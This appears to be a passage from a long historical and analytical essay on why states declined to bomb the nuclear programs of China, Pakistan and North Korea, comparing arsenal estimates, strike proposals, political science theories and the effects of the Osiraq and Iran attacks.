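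Long-range missiles took much longer. In 1965 Chinese leaders approved a plan to build four types of missile in eight years (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*). The largest, the DF-5, was meant to reach the continental United States, but China did not deploy it until 1981, and then only in tiny numbers. George Rathjens had correctly predicted in 1964 that China would not seriously threaten American cities for more than ten years, while the Pentagon's much more alarming forecast for 1980 was badly wrong.

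### The Soviet threat to attack in 1969

Khrushchev refused to discuss an attack on China's nuclear plants in 1963, but his successors threatened one six years later. On March 2, 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed, and killed dozens of them. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the ambush as a deterrent, to show that China would fight. The Soviet Union had been building up its forces along the border, and in 1968 it had invaded Czechoslovakia, another communist country that had defied it.

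Soviet leaders saw only aggression. The two armies fought a larger battle on the island on March 15. Over the following months Moscow kept proposing border talks but also hinted that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear plants.

On August 18 Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed those plants. Kennedy had wanted Harriman to ask Khrushchev much the same question. Burr (2001) published the American record of Davydov's conversation in a collection of declassified papers.

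American officials disagreed about what the Soviet question meant. The State Department treated it as a "curiosity" and thought an attack less likely than not. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Allen Whiting, who had foreseen the Chinese test of 1964, had just warned Kissinger that Soviet deployments on the border suggested an offensive was coming soon. William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, thought that a limited war between the two communist powers would be no disaster for the United States and might solve the problem of the Chinese bomb. Outside specialists advised the government to avoid any appearance of colluding with Moscow. Nixon was secretly trying to open relations with Beijing, so he had little reason to encourage an attack.

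On August 27 CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a strike. China had dismissed the earlier Soviet threats but took this news seriously, and when Moscow proposed talks again a few weeks later, Beijing agreed. Gerson considers this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a country to act. But the threats probably frightened Chinese leaders more than Moscow intended, and Mao and his colleagues began to suspect that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They left Beijing in mid-October, and on October 18 China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert, the only time it is known to have done so.

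Nobody outside Moscow knows whether Soviet leaders seriously intended to attack. American analysts doubted it, because bombing could not permanently remove the Chinese threat and might start a full-scale war. Premier Zhou Enlai had told a Pakistani visitor that such a war would "know no boundaries". The French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, told Nixon that Moscow was trying to "scare China stiff" so that Beijing would negotiate. Schumann's explanation fits the outcome best, because Moscow got the talks it wanted and did not attack.

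By 1969 China had a small number of bombs and missiles, and Soviet planners could not be certain of destroying them all. But according to Gerson, Chinese leaders had little confidence in these weapons and relied mainly on their enormous army and the prospect of a long war. It is harder to tell how much the bombs influenced Soviet leaders.

### China's small arsenal and its recent growth

The clashes of 1969 made the Soviet Union China's main enemy, and the Chinese rushed to produce an untested warhead for a missile that could reach Soviet cities. Once they judged in the 1980s that they could strike back at those cities, they stopped expanding the force and making fissile material. They did not think they needed many weapons. Mao had told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Zhang writes that this force could hardly retaliate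 against the United States, which by then was nearly an ally.

American forecasters repeatedly expected China to build more warheads than it did. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), part of the Federation of American Scientists' Nuclear Notebook series, reviews the record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. The independent estimate for 2019 was higher, about 290.

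China's arsenal grew just as forecasters had lowered their expectations. Since 2020 China has built some 320 silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields, and the Pentagon believes more than 100 of them hold missiles. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 600s in 2025 and reported that production had slowed. It still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but no longer repeats an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. Kristensen and colleagues similarly estimate 620 warheads, but they can reach the Pentagon's figure only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. China keeps nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. Kristensen and Korda think it had deployed at most 34 in January 2026.

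Some American officials think that China wants parity with the United States or a force with which to coerce its neighbors. Zhang argues, from Chinese-language sources, that Beijing is applying its old standard to the United States, which Chinese leaders came to see as their main adversary after 2011. They worried that it could destroy most of their missiles in a first strike and shoot down the rest. The size of the arsenal counts against parity as the goal, because even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile. It does not rule out coercion, since a force that could survive an American attack would also make it safer for China to threaten Taiwan or Japan.

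China has about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons, enough for roughly 1,000 warheads. In 2023 it reportedly began operating two large new centrifuge plants. One of them is at Lanzhou, which was on Robert Johnson's list of targets in 1964.

### The freeze at Yongbyon and its collapse

The Agreed Framework stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. Its largest effect was probably on plants that North Korea had not finished. In 1994 the country was building two bigger reactors and a second production line for its reprocessing plant. Sigal, in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, reports that these would have allowed it to make up to 30 more bombs a year. The unfinished reactors decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never completed them.

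Sigal, who wrote while the freeze was still in place, thought that North Korea had been trying since about 1990 to trade its weapons program for security and normal relations with the United States. He pointed out that it could have removed its spent fuel and extracted the plutonium at any time from 1992 on, but had put off doing so. North Korea's later behavior fits this theory only partly, because it kept the plutonium freeze but secretly began enriching uranium with help from A. Q. Khan. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, later wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. The North Koreans may have been cheating from the start, or they may have wanted insurance in case the Americans did not deliver. The first of the promised light-water reactors was due in 2003, but builders did not pour its foundations until August 2002.

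By October 2002 American analysts had concluded that North Korea was building an enrichment plant that could supply two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. That month James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang about the enrichment program. The Americans thought Kang Sok Ju, who had negotiated the 1994 agreement, admitted to it, but North Korea later denied that he had. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments in November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It restarted the reactor and reprocessed the 8,000 fuel rods. When the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited in January 2004, the North Koreans showed him an empty cooling pond and a jar of what they said was plutonium.

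Brent Scowcroft and Arnold Kanter had wanted to bomb the reprocessing plant in 1994 to stop North Korea from extracting plutonium from its spent fuel rods. In early 2003 President George W. Bush, who was about to invade Iraq, let North Korea go ahead. His officials thought that keeping the 1994 agreement would reward North Korea for cheating by pursuing uranium enrichment. But the enrichment plant was still years from making bomb material, while the rods could yield plutonium within months. In 2007 an American intelligence official told the Senate that the agencies had only moderate confidence that North Korea had a production-scale enrichment program.

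North Korea showed that its enrichment program was real in November 2010, when it took Hecker through a hall at Yongbyon with about 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was in the fuel factory, one of the buildings Ashton Carter's planners had marked for destruction in 1994.

### Strike proposals in 2006 and 2017

In June 2006 North Korea prepared to test a long-range missile. Ashton Carter and William Perry, who had both worked on the 1994 strike plan, urged Bush in the Washington Post to destroy the missile on its launch pad with a cruise missile from a submarine. The strike would have been preventive, because North Korea was preparing a test, not an attack. They chose the North Korean missile as the target partly because it was still visible, whereas American intelligence no longer knew where the plutonium was. Vice President Dick Cheney answered that a country that starts shooting had better be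 prepared to fire more than one shot. North Korea launched the missile in July, and it failed in less than a minute. On October 9 North Korea exploded its first nuclear device, with a yield of less than a kiloton.

North Korea conducted five more nuclear tests, in 2009, 2013, 2016 (twice) and 2017. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* puts the yield of the last one at 100 to 370 kilotons. North Korea also tested three intercontinental missiles in 2017. President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury", and his national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, spoke publicly of preventive war as an option. Newspapers reported that officials were considering a limited "bloody nose" attack to frighten North Korea without starting a war. The administration denied having such a strategy.

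Military officers saw little prospect of eliminating the weapons with a limited attack. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont of the Joint Staff wrote to two members of Congress that only a ground invasion could find and destroy all the nuclear sites with complete certainty. Victor Cha, a former White House official whom Trump had considered for ambassador to South Korea, argued in January 2018 that a strike would only delay the program and would endanger the many Americans living in South Korea. A limited "bloody nose" strike also depended on North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, recognizing that the attack was small and accepting it. Ashton Carter had hoped for similar restraint in 1994 from Kim's grandfather, who had at most one or two bombs.

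The table shows how the problem changed. The figures for weapons are rough estimates.

| | 1994 | 2006 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed target | The Yongbyon complex | One missile on its launch pad | Never settled in public |
| Fissile material | Mostly in fuel rods at Yongbyon, not yet separated | Separated plutonium, location unknown | Plutonium and enriched uranium, location unknown, with at least one enrichment plant outside Yongbyon |
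| Nuclear weapons | None to two | Material for several, but no test yet | Ten to sixty |
| Means of retaliation | Artillery near Seoul and short-range missiles | Also missiles able to reach Japan | Also missiles that might reach American cities |

Trump and Kim met in Singapore in 2018 and in Hanoi in February 2019. In Hanoi, Kim offered to close facilities at Yongbyon in return for relief from most sanctions. Trump wanted other sites included, and the talks failed. In 1994, closing Yongbyon would have shut down North Korea's whole known program, but by 2019 it would have left at least one enrichment plant running.

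North Korea now has four uranium enrichment facilities in operation, according to South Korea's unification minister. The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that builders added an extension to the oldest one between mid-September and late October of this year. The IAEA has to rely on satellite pictures because North Korea expelled its inspectors again in 2009, after letting them return in 2007. *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) identified another large building going up beside the reactor at the start of December.

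Kristensen and Korda think that North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had the material for at least 90. Most of that material must be enriched uranium rather than plutonium, the route to a bomb that planners were trying to close in 1994. NTI puts the plutonium stock at 66 to 81 kilograms, enough for eleven to thirteen bombs if each uses six kilograms, as the Nagasaki bomb did.

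Estimates of North Korea's arsenal vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) gave about 50 assembled warheads. The Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* (2026) reports that Trump put the number at 57 in August 2026. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) describes a think tank's much higher estimate, which is based on production rates and the recent expansion. An estimate based on production is the number of warheads North Korea could have built, so it will usually be higher than the number it has assembled.

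North Korea probably has few missiles that can carry these warheads to the United States. American intelligence counted ten or fewer intercontinental missiles in 2025 and thought there could be 50 by 2035, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026). The types North Korea has tested could reach all of the United States.

### Pakistan's tests and its arsenal

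American aid protected Pakistan's program only as long as the Afghan war lasted. A 1985 law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush signed the certificates until 1989, when the Soviet army left Afghanistan. In October 1990 Bush declined to sign, and most of the aid stopped. By then Pakistan almost certainly had the parts for a bomb.

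India tested five nuclear devices on May 11 and 13, 1998. Clinton offered Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif aid and aircraft if Pakistan did not test, but Sharif was under heavy pressure at home to match India. Pakistan announced five tests on May 28 and a sixth two days later.

In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency overestimated the future Chinese arsenal but underestimated the Pakistani one, predicting that Pakistan would have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 170, with perhaps 200 by the late 2020s. Pakistan is still enriching uranium at Kahuta and may have completed a second enrichment plant. It has also built four reactors at Khushab that produce plutonium.

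By the start of 2024, Pakistan had about 5,300 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. Kahuta would have needed more than 300 years to make that much at its initial capacity. The uranium and Pakistan's 580 kilograms of plutonium would together be enough for 308 to 569 simple warheads. Kristensen and colleagues estimate far fewer warheads because Pakistan probably keeps some material in reserve and does not have enough missiles and aircraft for several hundred weapons.

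| Country | SIPRI, January 2026 | Latest Nuclear Notebook | American officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 620 | About 620 (2026) | Low 600s (Pentagon, 2025) |
| Pakistan | About 170 | About 170 (2025) | 60 to 80 by 2020 (forecast of 1999) |
| North Korea | Around 60 assembled, material for at least 90 | About 50 assembled, material for up to 90 (2024) | 57 (Trump, August 2026) |

Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both sets of estimates in the first two columns, so the close agreement between the columns is not independent confirmation. They are more confident in their estimates for China than in those for Pakistan or North Korea.

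### Khan's customers

A. Q. Khan began selling centrifuge technology while Pakistan was still receiving American aid. In 1987 his associates met Iranian officials in Dubai and sold them drawings and sample parts, and Iran bought more in the mid-1990s. The first centrifuges Iran installed at Natanz were copies of a Pakistani model.

Libya wanted a complete program, and from 1997 Khan's network supplied it with centrifuges and parts. The network also took an order for 10,000 more centrifuges, some of whose parts came from a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted to Italy. In December Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up the program. The documents Libya handed over included a bomb design with notes in Chinese. Experts identified it as a warhead design that China had tested on a missile in 1966 and passed to Pakistan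 in the early 1980s.

Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Musharraf insisted that Khan had acted without the government's knowledge. In 2008 Khan claimed that the army had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea. Both men had an interest in blaming someone else, but it is hard to believe that nobody in the army noticed heavy equipment leaving the country's most closely guarded plant.

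Israel's reported fear of an "Islamic bomb" in Arab hands was partly justified. Pakistan is not known to have given anyone a finished weapon, but Khan sold the means of making one to Libya and Iran. Iran became a much greater worry for Israel than any Arab state. Ashton Carter feared that North Korea would sell plutonium. It is not known to have done so, but it helped Syria build the reactor at al Kibar that Israel bombed in 2007.

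### The feared wave of Asian bombs

Kennedy's advisers had expected a Chinese bomb to lead other countries to seek their own, and India did, followed by Pakistan. Within weeks of the Chinese test, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri allowed Homi Bhabha to begin preliminary work on nuclear explosives. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and it did not trust the United States or the Soviet Union to protect it. National prestige and domestic politics also played a part, which helps explain why India waited almost ten years to test.

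The spread of nuclear weapons set off by the Chinese test stopped there. Taiwan and South Korea both began secret weapons programs but ended them under American pressure. Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed under American protection. The American estimate of October 1964, which had named only India, was close to right about the effects of the Chinese test. It missed Israel, which probably had its first weapons by 1967, but Israel was not reacting to China.

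### Whether the new nuclear states became more cautious

Kennedy expected the bomb to make China more dangerous, but Robert Johnson thought it might make the country more careful, and Khrushchev told Harriman that it would. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz later argued that new nuclear states become cautious because any war might end in their destruction.

China's record does not fully support either view. It has never used a nuclear weapon, and its wars since 1964 have been smaller than the Korean War, which it fought before it had the bomb. In 1979 it invaded Vietnam and withdrew within a month. But its attack on Soviet troops at Zhenbao was hardly cautious, since the Soviet Union was a nuclear superpower. Gerson finds that the bomb made China neither bolder nor more careful in its decision to attack.

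North Korea has also behaved much as it did before it had a bomb, when it tried to kill South Korean presidents in 1968 and 1983. In 2010, according to an international investigation, it sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and later that year it shelled a South Korean island.

India and Pakistan are the hardest test because they have fought each other so often. In early 1999, less than a year after the nuclear tests, Pakistani soldiers disguised as local militants occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the cease-fire line near Kargil, in Kashmir. India discovered them in May and spent two months driving them out. The fighting killed around a thousand people on the two sides. In July Clinton persuaded Sharif to withdraw the remaining troops.

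Pakistan had tried something similar in 1965, when it sent infiltrators into Kashmir, and India responded by invading Pakistan across the international border. In 1999 India ordered its army and air force to stay on their own side of the cease-fire line, although this increased their losses. Nuclear weapons probably helped persuade Pakistani generals that a small attack was safe, and they gave India a strong reason to keep its response small. American pressure and India's wish to look like the victim also contributed to its restraint.

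India has since become less restrained. In February 2019, after a suicide bombing in Kashmir, its aircraft bombed a target near the Pakistani town of Balakot. Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft in the fighting that followed and convened the body that controls its nuclear weapons. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets deep inside Pakistan, including air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda believe have nuclear missions. Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who had built up Pakistan's nuclear command, had claimed in 2015 that its short-range nuclear weapons "blocked the avenues for serious military operations" by India.

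Both governments tried to keep the fighting conventional, and it ended after four days. Supporters of nuclear deterrence could point out that the two countries have not fought a full-scale war since 1971. Matt Korda, whom Dawn quoted soon afterwards, concluded that nuclear weapons "do not prevent conflict" and that they add a risk of catastrophic miscalculation. These views are compatible, because the weapons may make leaders avoid a large war but leave them willing to fight small ones, any of which could get out of control.

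An incident in May 2025 shows how that might happen. Local people filmed an explosion at the Kirana Hills, near the air base at Sargodha, where Pakistan has tunnels that may hold nuclear weapons or missiles. An Indian air marshal denied that India had targeted the site. In August 2026 Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the fighting, said that an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, may have hit the hills by accident. He said the drone had run out of fuel while hunting for radars near Sargodha (Sharma 2026, *Kirana Hills Strike*).

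It is unclear whether the 1988 agreement against attacking nuclear installations covered the Kirana Hills, because the lists of installations that the two governments exchange are secret. The explosion caused no known casualties or damage, but Pakistani commanders did not hear the explanation until fifteen months later. During the fighting, they had only India's assurance that it was not attacking their nuclear forces, while Indian missiles were hitting the adjacent air base.

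## Why the strikes were declined, and whether they would have worked

China, Pakistan and North Korea each had a period when a stronger country could have bombed their most important nuclear plants and had some reason to do so. The governments that held back each had several motives and seldom ranked them. The table below is an attempt to rank them. The United States and India have separate entries for Pakistan because they held back for different reasons.

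A constraint is "decisive" if the government would probably have attacked, or come much closer to attacking, had the constraint not existed. It is "contributing" if officials took it seriously but had other reasons that would probably have been enough to prevent an attack. It is "absent" if no known evidence suggests that it held anyone back. A finding of "absent" is weak for American policy toward Kahuta, because few CIA or Pentagon papers on it are public.

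| Constraint | China (United States, 1964) | Pakistan (United States, 1979–85) | Pakistan (India, 1981–84) | North Korea (United States, 1994) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Decisive: Lyndon Johnson avoided war with China even after his election | Absent: Pakistan could not reach the United States | Decisive: Pakistan threatened Trombay | Decisive: Seoul was within artillery range |
| Incomplete intelligence | Contributing: planners knew they might miss plants | Absent: Washington had found Kahuta by early 1979 | Absent: India knew the target | Contributing: nobody knew where any older plutonium was |
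| Short delay | Contributing: a few years at best | Absent | Absent: American analysts expected a delay of several years | Contributing: officials did not expect to end the program |
| Allies and partners | Contributing: Moscow refused to cooperate | Absent: covert action needed no ally's consent | Contributing: Washington might have helped Pakistan | Contributing: South Korea feared a war |
| Domestic politics | Contributing: the election was seven weeks away | Absent: Congress wanted more pressure on Pakistan | Absent: some of Gandhi's aides urged an attack | Absent: critics thought Clinton too soft |
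| Law and reputation | Contributing: an "unprovoked" attack was hard to justify | Absent | Contributing: officials expected condemnation | Absent: officials worried more about South Korea's consent |
| A competing priority | Absent: the Vietnam War even offered an occasion to attack | Decisive: Washington wanted a friendly Pakistan, then needed it for the Afghan war | Absent | Absent |
| Belief that the bomb could be lived with | Decisive: a political nuisance did not justify a war | Contributing: by mid-1979 Washington was drawing the line at a test | Contributing: India could build its own bomb | Absent: Perry thought the program too dangerous to accept |

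The United States decided against striking China mainly because the risk of war was too high to accept over a bomb that looked like a nuisance. Kennedy, who considered the bomb intolerable, might have accepted the same risk to stop it.

The North Korean case shows that a government can decline to strike even when it considers a nuclear-armed adversary unacceptable. Perry later wrote, in a passage Fuhrmann quotes, that he and his colleagues were "prepared to risk a war to stop" the program. They still tried sanctions and talks first, because they expected the war to be terrible. South Korea also feared that war, but it did not oppose force in general. According to Fuhrmann, it had seriously considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991.

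Law and reputation mattered less than public arguments about preventive war might suggest. Fuhrmann cites the fear in New Delhi that "the international community would condemn us" as one reason India did not strike Kahuta. That fear was probably real, but the threat to Trombay would have been a stronger reason to hold back, and it would have applied even if no foreign government had objected.

### The choice as an inequality

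A government that weighs costs and benefits should strike only if

*h* × *D* × *v* > *w* × *C* + *P*

where *h* is the chance of hitting the vital sites, *D* the years of delay if the attack succeeds, and *v* the value of each year's delay. On the other side, *w* is the chance that the attack starts a war, *C* the cost of that war, and *P* the political cost of attacking.

Suppose, for comparison, that a major conventional war in Asia does 100 units of harm and a nuclear war does 1,000. If a rival's bomb adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war each year, then a year without that bomb prevents one unit of expected harm.

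The numbers in the next table are illustrative. The delay for China is the midpoint of Robert Johnson's estimate, and each year of delay is given a low value because he thought the bomb would change little. For North Korea, the even chance of war is a guess based on Perry's statement that some military response was "quite likely", and the five-year delay is a guess at what Ashton Carter meant by "many years". The other figures are rough assumptions. The "reversal" columns give the value at which a strike would start to look worthwhile, all else being equal.

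| Term | China, September 1964 | Reversal | North Korea, June 1994 | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the vital sites (*h*) | 0.5 | None | 0.9 | None |
| Years of delay (*D*) | 4.5 | 30 | 5 | About 10 |
| Value of a year's delay (*v*) | 1 | About 7 | 6 | About 12 |
| Chance of war (*w*) | 0.1 | None | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Cost of the war (*C*) | 100 | None | 100 | 44 |
| Political cost (*P*) | 5 | None | 5 | None |
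| Benefit of striking | 2.25 | | 27 | |
| Cost of striking | 15 | | 55 | |

For China, the answer depends on how much a year's delay was worth. Better bombers or intelligence would not have changed it, since even a strike certain to succeed would have been worth only 4.5 units. Nor would removing all risk of war, because the political damage alone exceeds the benefit. But if a year's delay was worth ten units, as someone who shared Kennedy's alarm might have said, the benefit rises to 22.5 units and the strike looks justified.

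Soviet cooperation could make an attack worthwhile for anyone between those positions. At three units a year, the benefit is 6.75 units, well below the 15 units of harm from the United States attacking alone. If Moscow's help cut the chance of war to 0.02 and the political harm to 3 units, the total harm would fall to 5 units, less than the benefit. Lyndon Johnson's decision of September 1964 followed this pattern.

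For North Korea, the chance of war is the term most likely to reverse the answer. A ten-year delay was a lot to expect when North Korea could rebuild underground, and Ashton Carter could have defended a higher value for each year of delay because he feared that plutonium might be sold. But informed people disagreed most about the chance of war. Carter hoped that a warning would keep North Korea from responding, which might mean a one-in-ten chance of war and a cost of only 15 units. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005) quotes General Luck, the American commander in Korea, who expected the opposite: "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." If Luck was right, the cost was about 105 units.

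By this arithmetic, the decision whether to attack China depends on whether the chance of a nuclear war each year is one in a thousand or seven in a thousand. No intelligence agency can estimate such a probability that precisely. Leaders had to rely on their general beliefs about nuclear weapons, or on how much they disliked the other government.

A strike that passed the test would not necessarily have been the best choice, because the inequality compares it only with doing nothing. North Korea accepted a freeze that stopped its plutonium production for eight years. At six units a year, the freeze was worth 48 units, minus the price of the fuel oil and the reactor project. A strike with no risk of war would have been worth 22. Nobody in 1994 knew how long the freeze would last, but even four years would have been worth 24.

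### Three explanations from political science

Political scientists' main theories of when governments attack nuclear programs each focus on one part of the inequality and are weaker at explaining cases where another part mattered more.

Fuhrmann and Kreps explain attacks by the size of the threat. In their data for 1941 to 2000, states were more likely to attack a nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. An online atlas of replications records a later rerun of the original data and code, which reproduced the result for their measure of earlier violent conflict almost exactly. The rerun confirms the calculation but does not test how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

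The theory correctly predicts which states would consider attacking. The United States had fought both China and North Korea in the Korean War, and India had fought Pakistan repeatedly. All three targets had authoritarian governments at the time. The United States had never fought Pakistan and usually treated it as a partner, and American officials seem only to have discussed covert action against Kahuta.

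But the theory does not explain why the attacks did not happen. The data combine attacks that governments carried out with those they seriously considered, so a strike that a leader planned and then rejected can count as a success for the theory. For the same reason, the finding that retaliation does not deter may mean only that the prospect of retaliation does not stop a government from drawing up a plan. It can still stop the government from carrying out the plan, as happened with the American planning against China in 1963 and against Yongbyon in 1994.

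Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, compares American presidents and Israeli prime ministers in *All Options on the Table* and argues that leaders' own beliefs explain preventive attacks better than the distribution of power or the structure of government. In an earlier article, she divided leaders into pessimists, who expect the spread of nuclear weapons to be disastrous, and optimists, who think that fear of nuclear war will make everyone careful. In her account, an optimist who also thinks a particular country can be deterred should not even consider attacking it.

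Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson are a good test of Whitlark's argument because they faced the same target within a year of each other and shared many advisers. Whitlark classifies Kennedy as a pessimist and Johnson as a weak optimist. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, accepts most of this contrast but finds it hard to reconcile Johnson's optimism with his later work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also notes that Johnson inherited studies Kennedy had ordered and so had less need to request new ones. Whitlark counts a leader as considering force only if he puts officials to work on it and requests feasibility studies. By that standard Johnson may not have considered an attack, but he approved an approach to Moscow about joint military action, so it is hard to say he had ruled out force.

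The other cases fit less well. Whitlark lists George H. W. Bush as not considering force against North Korea, although Volpe notes that senior members of that administration, including Cheney, were strong pessimists. They avoided the option of force because they feared that discussing it would damage their diplomacy. Whitlark also lists Jimmy Carter as not considering an attack on Pakistan. That seems right, but his administration's long campaign against Pakistani purchases suggests that it did not think another nuclear power would be harmless. Clinton's officials planned an attack on Yongbyon but did not carry it out. Beliefs may determine whether a leader asks for a plan, but they explain less about his decision once he has seen the expected casualties.

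In a third group of theories, the decision to attack depends on the losses expected from war. In the basic version, which Volpe takes from the political scientist James Fearon, a country has reason to attack a rising rival if the expected decline in its own power is large compared with the losses it would suffer in the fighting. The rival cannot solve the problem by promising to behave well later, because it may break the promise once it is stronger. Sobek, Foster and Robison argue that a bomb program takes years, which gives opponents both a reason and an opportunity to settle their quarrels by force before it is finished.

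Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro build on this reasoning to argue that a threatened country can usually get the bomb only if it is strong enough to inflict heavy losses on an attacker in a preventive war, or if a powerful ally protects it. China had an enormous army. North Korea was much weaker than the United States, but its artillery could hit Seoul. Pakistan was weaker than India, but its partner, the United States, supplied the F-16s that made its threat to Trombay believable.

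This is the best of the three explanations for why the attacks did not happen. It covers American policy toward Kahuta if the "cost" includes losing Pakistan as a partner, but a definition that broad would fit almost any decision not to attack. It also can't explain the difference between Kennedy and Johnson without Whitlark's point about beliefs, since a war with China would have been about equally damaging for both.

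These theories mostly concern whether a government was frightened enough to attack and could withstand the consequences. They explain little about how long a strike would have delayed a nuclear program. The historical record of attacks is more useful for judging whether a strike would have worked.

### Osiraq and the record of earlier attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime raids delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the bombs often missed or the attackers did not know where the important plants were. The attacks that caused a delay came well before the target was close to having a bomb, which is also when international law offers the least justification for attacking.

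The raid on Osiraq in June 1981 is the most disputed case. Eight Israeli F-16s destroyed a French-built research reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started up. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later claimed that the raid had delayed Iraq's program by up to fifteen years. Supporters also argue that it prevented Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons before the Gulf War of 1991, after which inspectors dismantled the program.

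Reiter thinks the raid achieved very little. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. In late 1979 the Iraqis expected about 2 kilograms a year, so they would have needed four years to get the 8 kilograms that the IAEA assumes for a first bomb. The CIA estimated only 1 kilogram a year. The French thought 4 kilograms a year were possible and the Israelis 8, but only if nobody interfered.

French technicians, who worked at the site every day, and IAEA inspectors, who visited regularly, would probably have interfered with any Iraqi attempt to make plutonium there. To make enough for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move heavy, highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have used more fuel than normal research required, and France could have stopped supplying it.

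After the raid, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from prison to work on a secret program. According to Reiter, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to hide and scatter their plants. By 1990 Iraq was working on centrifuges, and the proliferation specialist David Albright later estimated that it could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

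Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid, replies that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to the more difficult uranium route. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) agrees with this point but not with his overall conclusion. Using new Iraqi sources, she finds that Iraq had no nuclear weapons program before the attack. The raid led Saddam to start one in secret, and despite "gross inefficiencies" the program was close to success ten years later. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarizes her work and describes political support for a bomb before 1981 as "inconsistent at best".

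Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about Iraq's intentions before the raid. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whose reliability several colleagues and weapons inspectors have questioned. Both think the raid made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Some of the program's later growth might have happened anyway, because Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran. The raid probably ended Iraq's pursuit of a poor route to the bomb, but it also gave Saddam another reason to try a better one.

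In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer expects the effect of an attack to depend on how advanced the target's program is. A country with very little equipment may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A country in the middle of its program might give up or try harder. One that can already make its own fissile material will probably rebuild, and may go faster. By this standard, Kahuta in 1981, when it still depended on smuggled parts, was the best of the three targets. China in September 1964 was the worst, because it could already enrich uranium and had built a bomb.

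### The attacks on Iran

Iran is a more recent test, and a harder one for supporters of preventive strikes. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce bomb-grade uranium and build a weapon within three to six months of deciding to. After Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants that month, the agencies raised the estimate to between nine months and a year. Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026) reports that the estimate had not changed by May 2026, two months after a second, larger war began.

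So the bombing added only about six months to the time Iran would need, because the highly enriched uranium it had already made probably survived. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment that 265 to 287 kilograms of it may still be at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordow. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without heavy equipment if workers can get into the tunnels. American officials have considered sending troops to take it.

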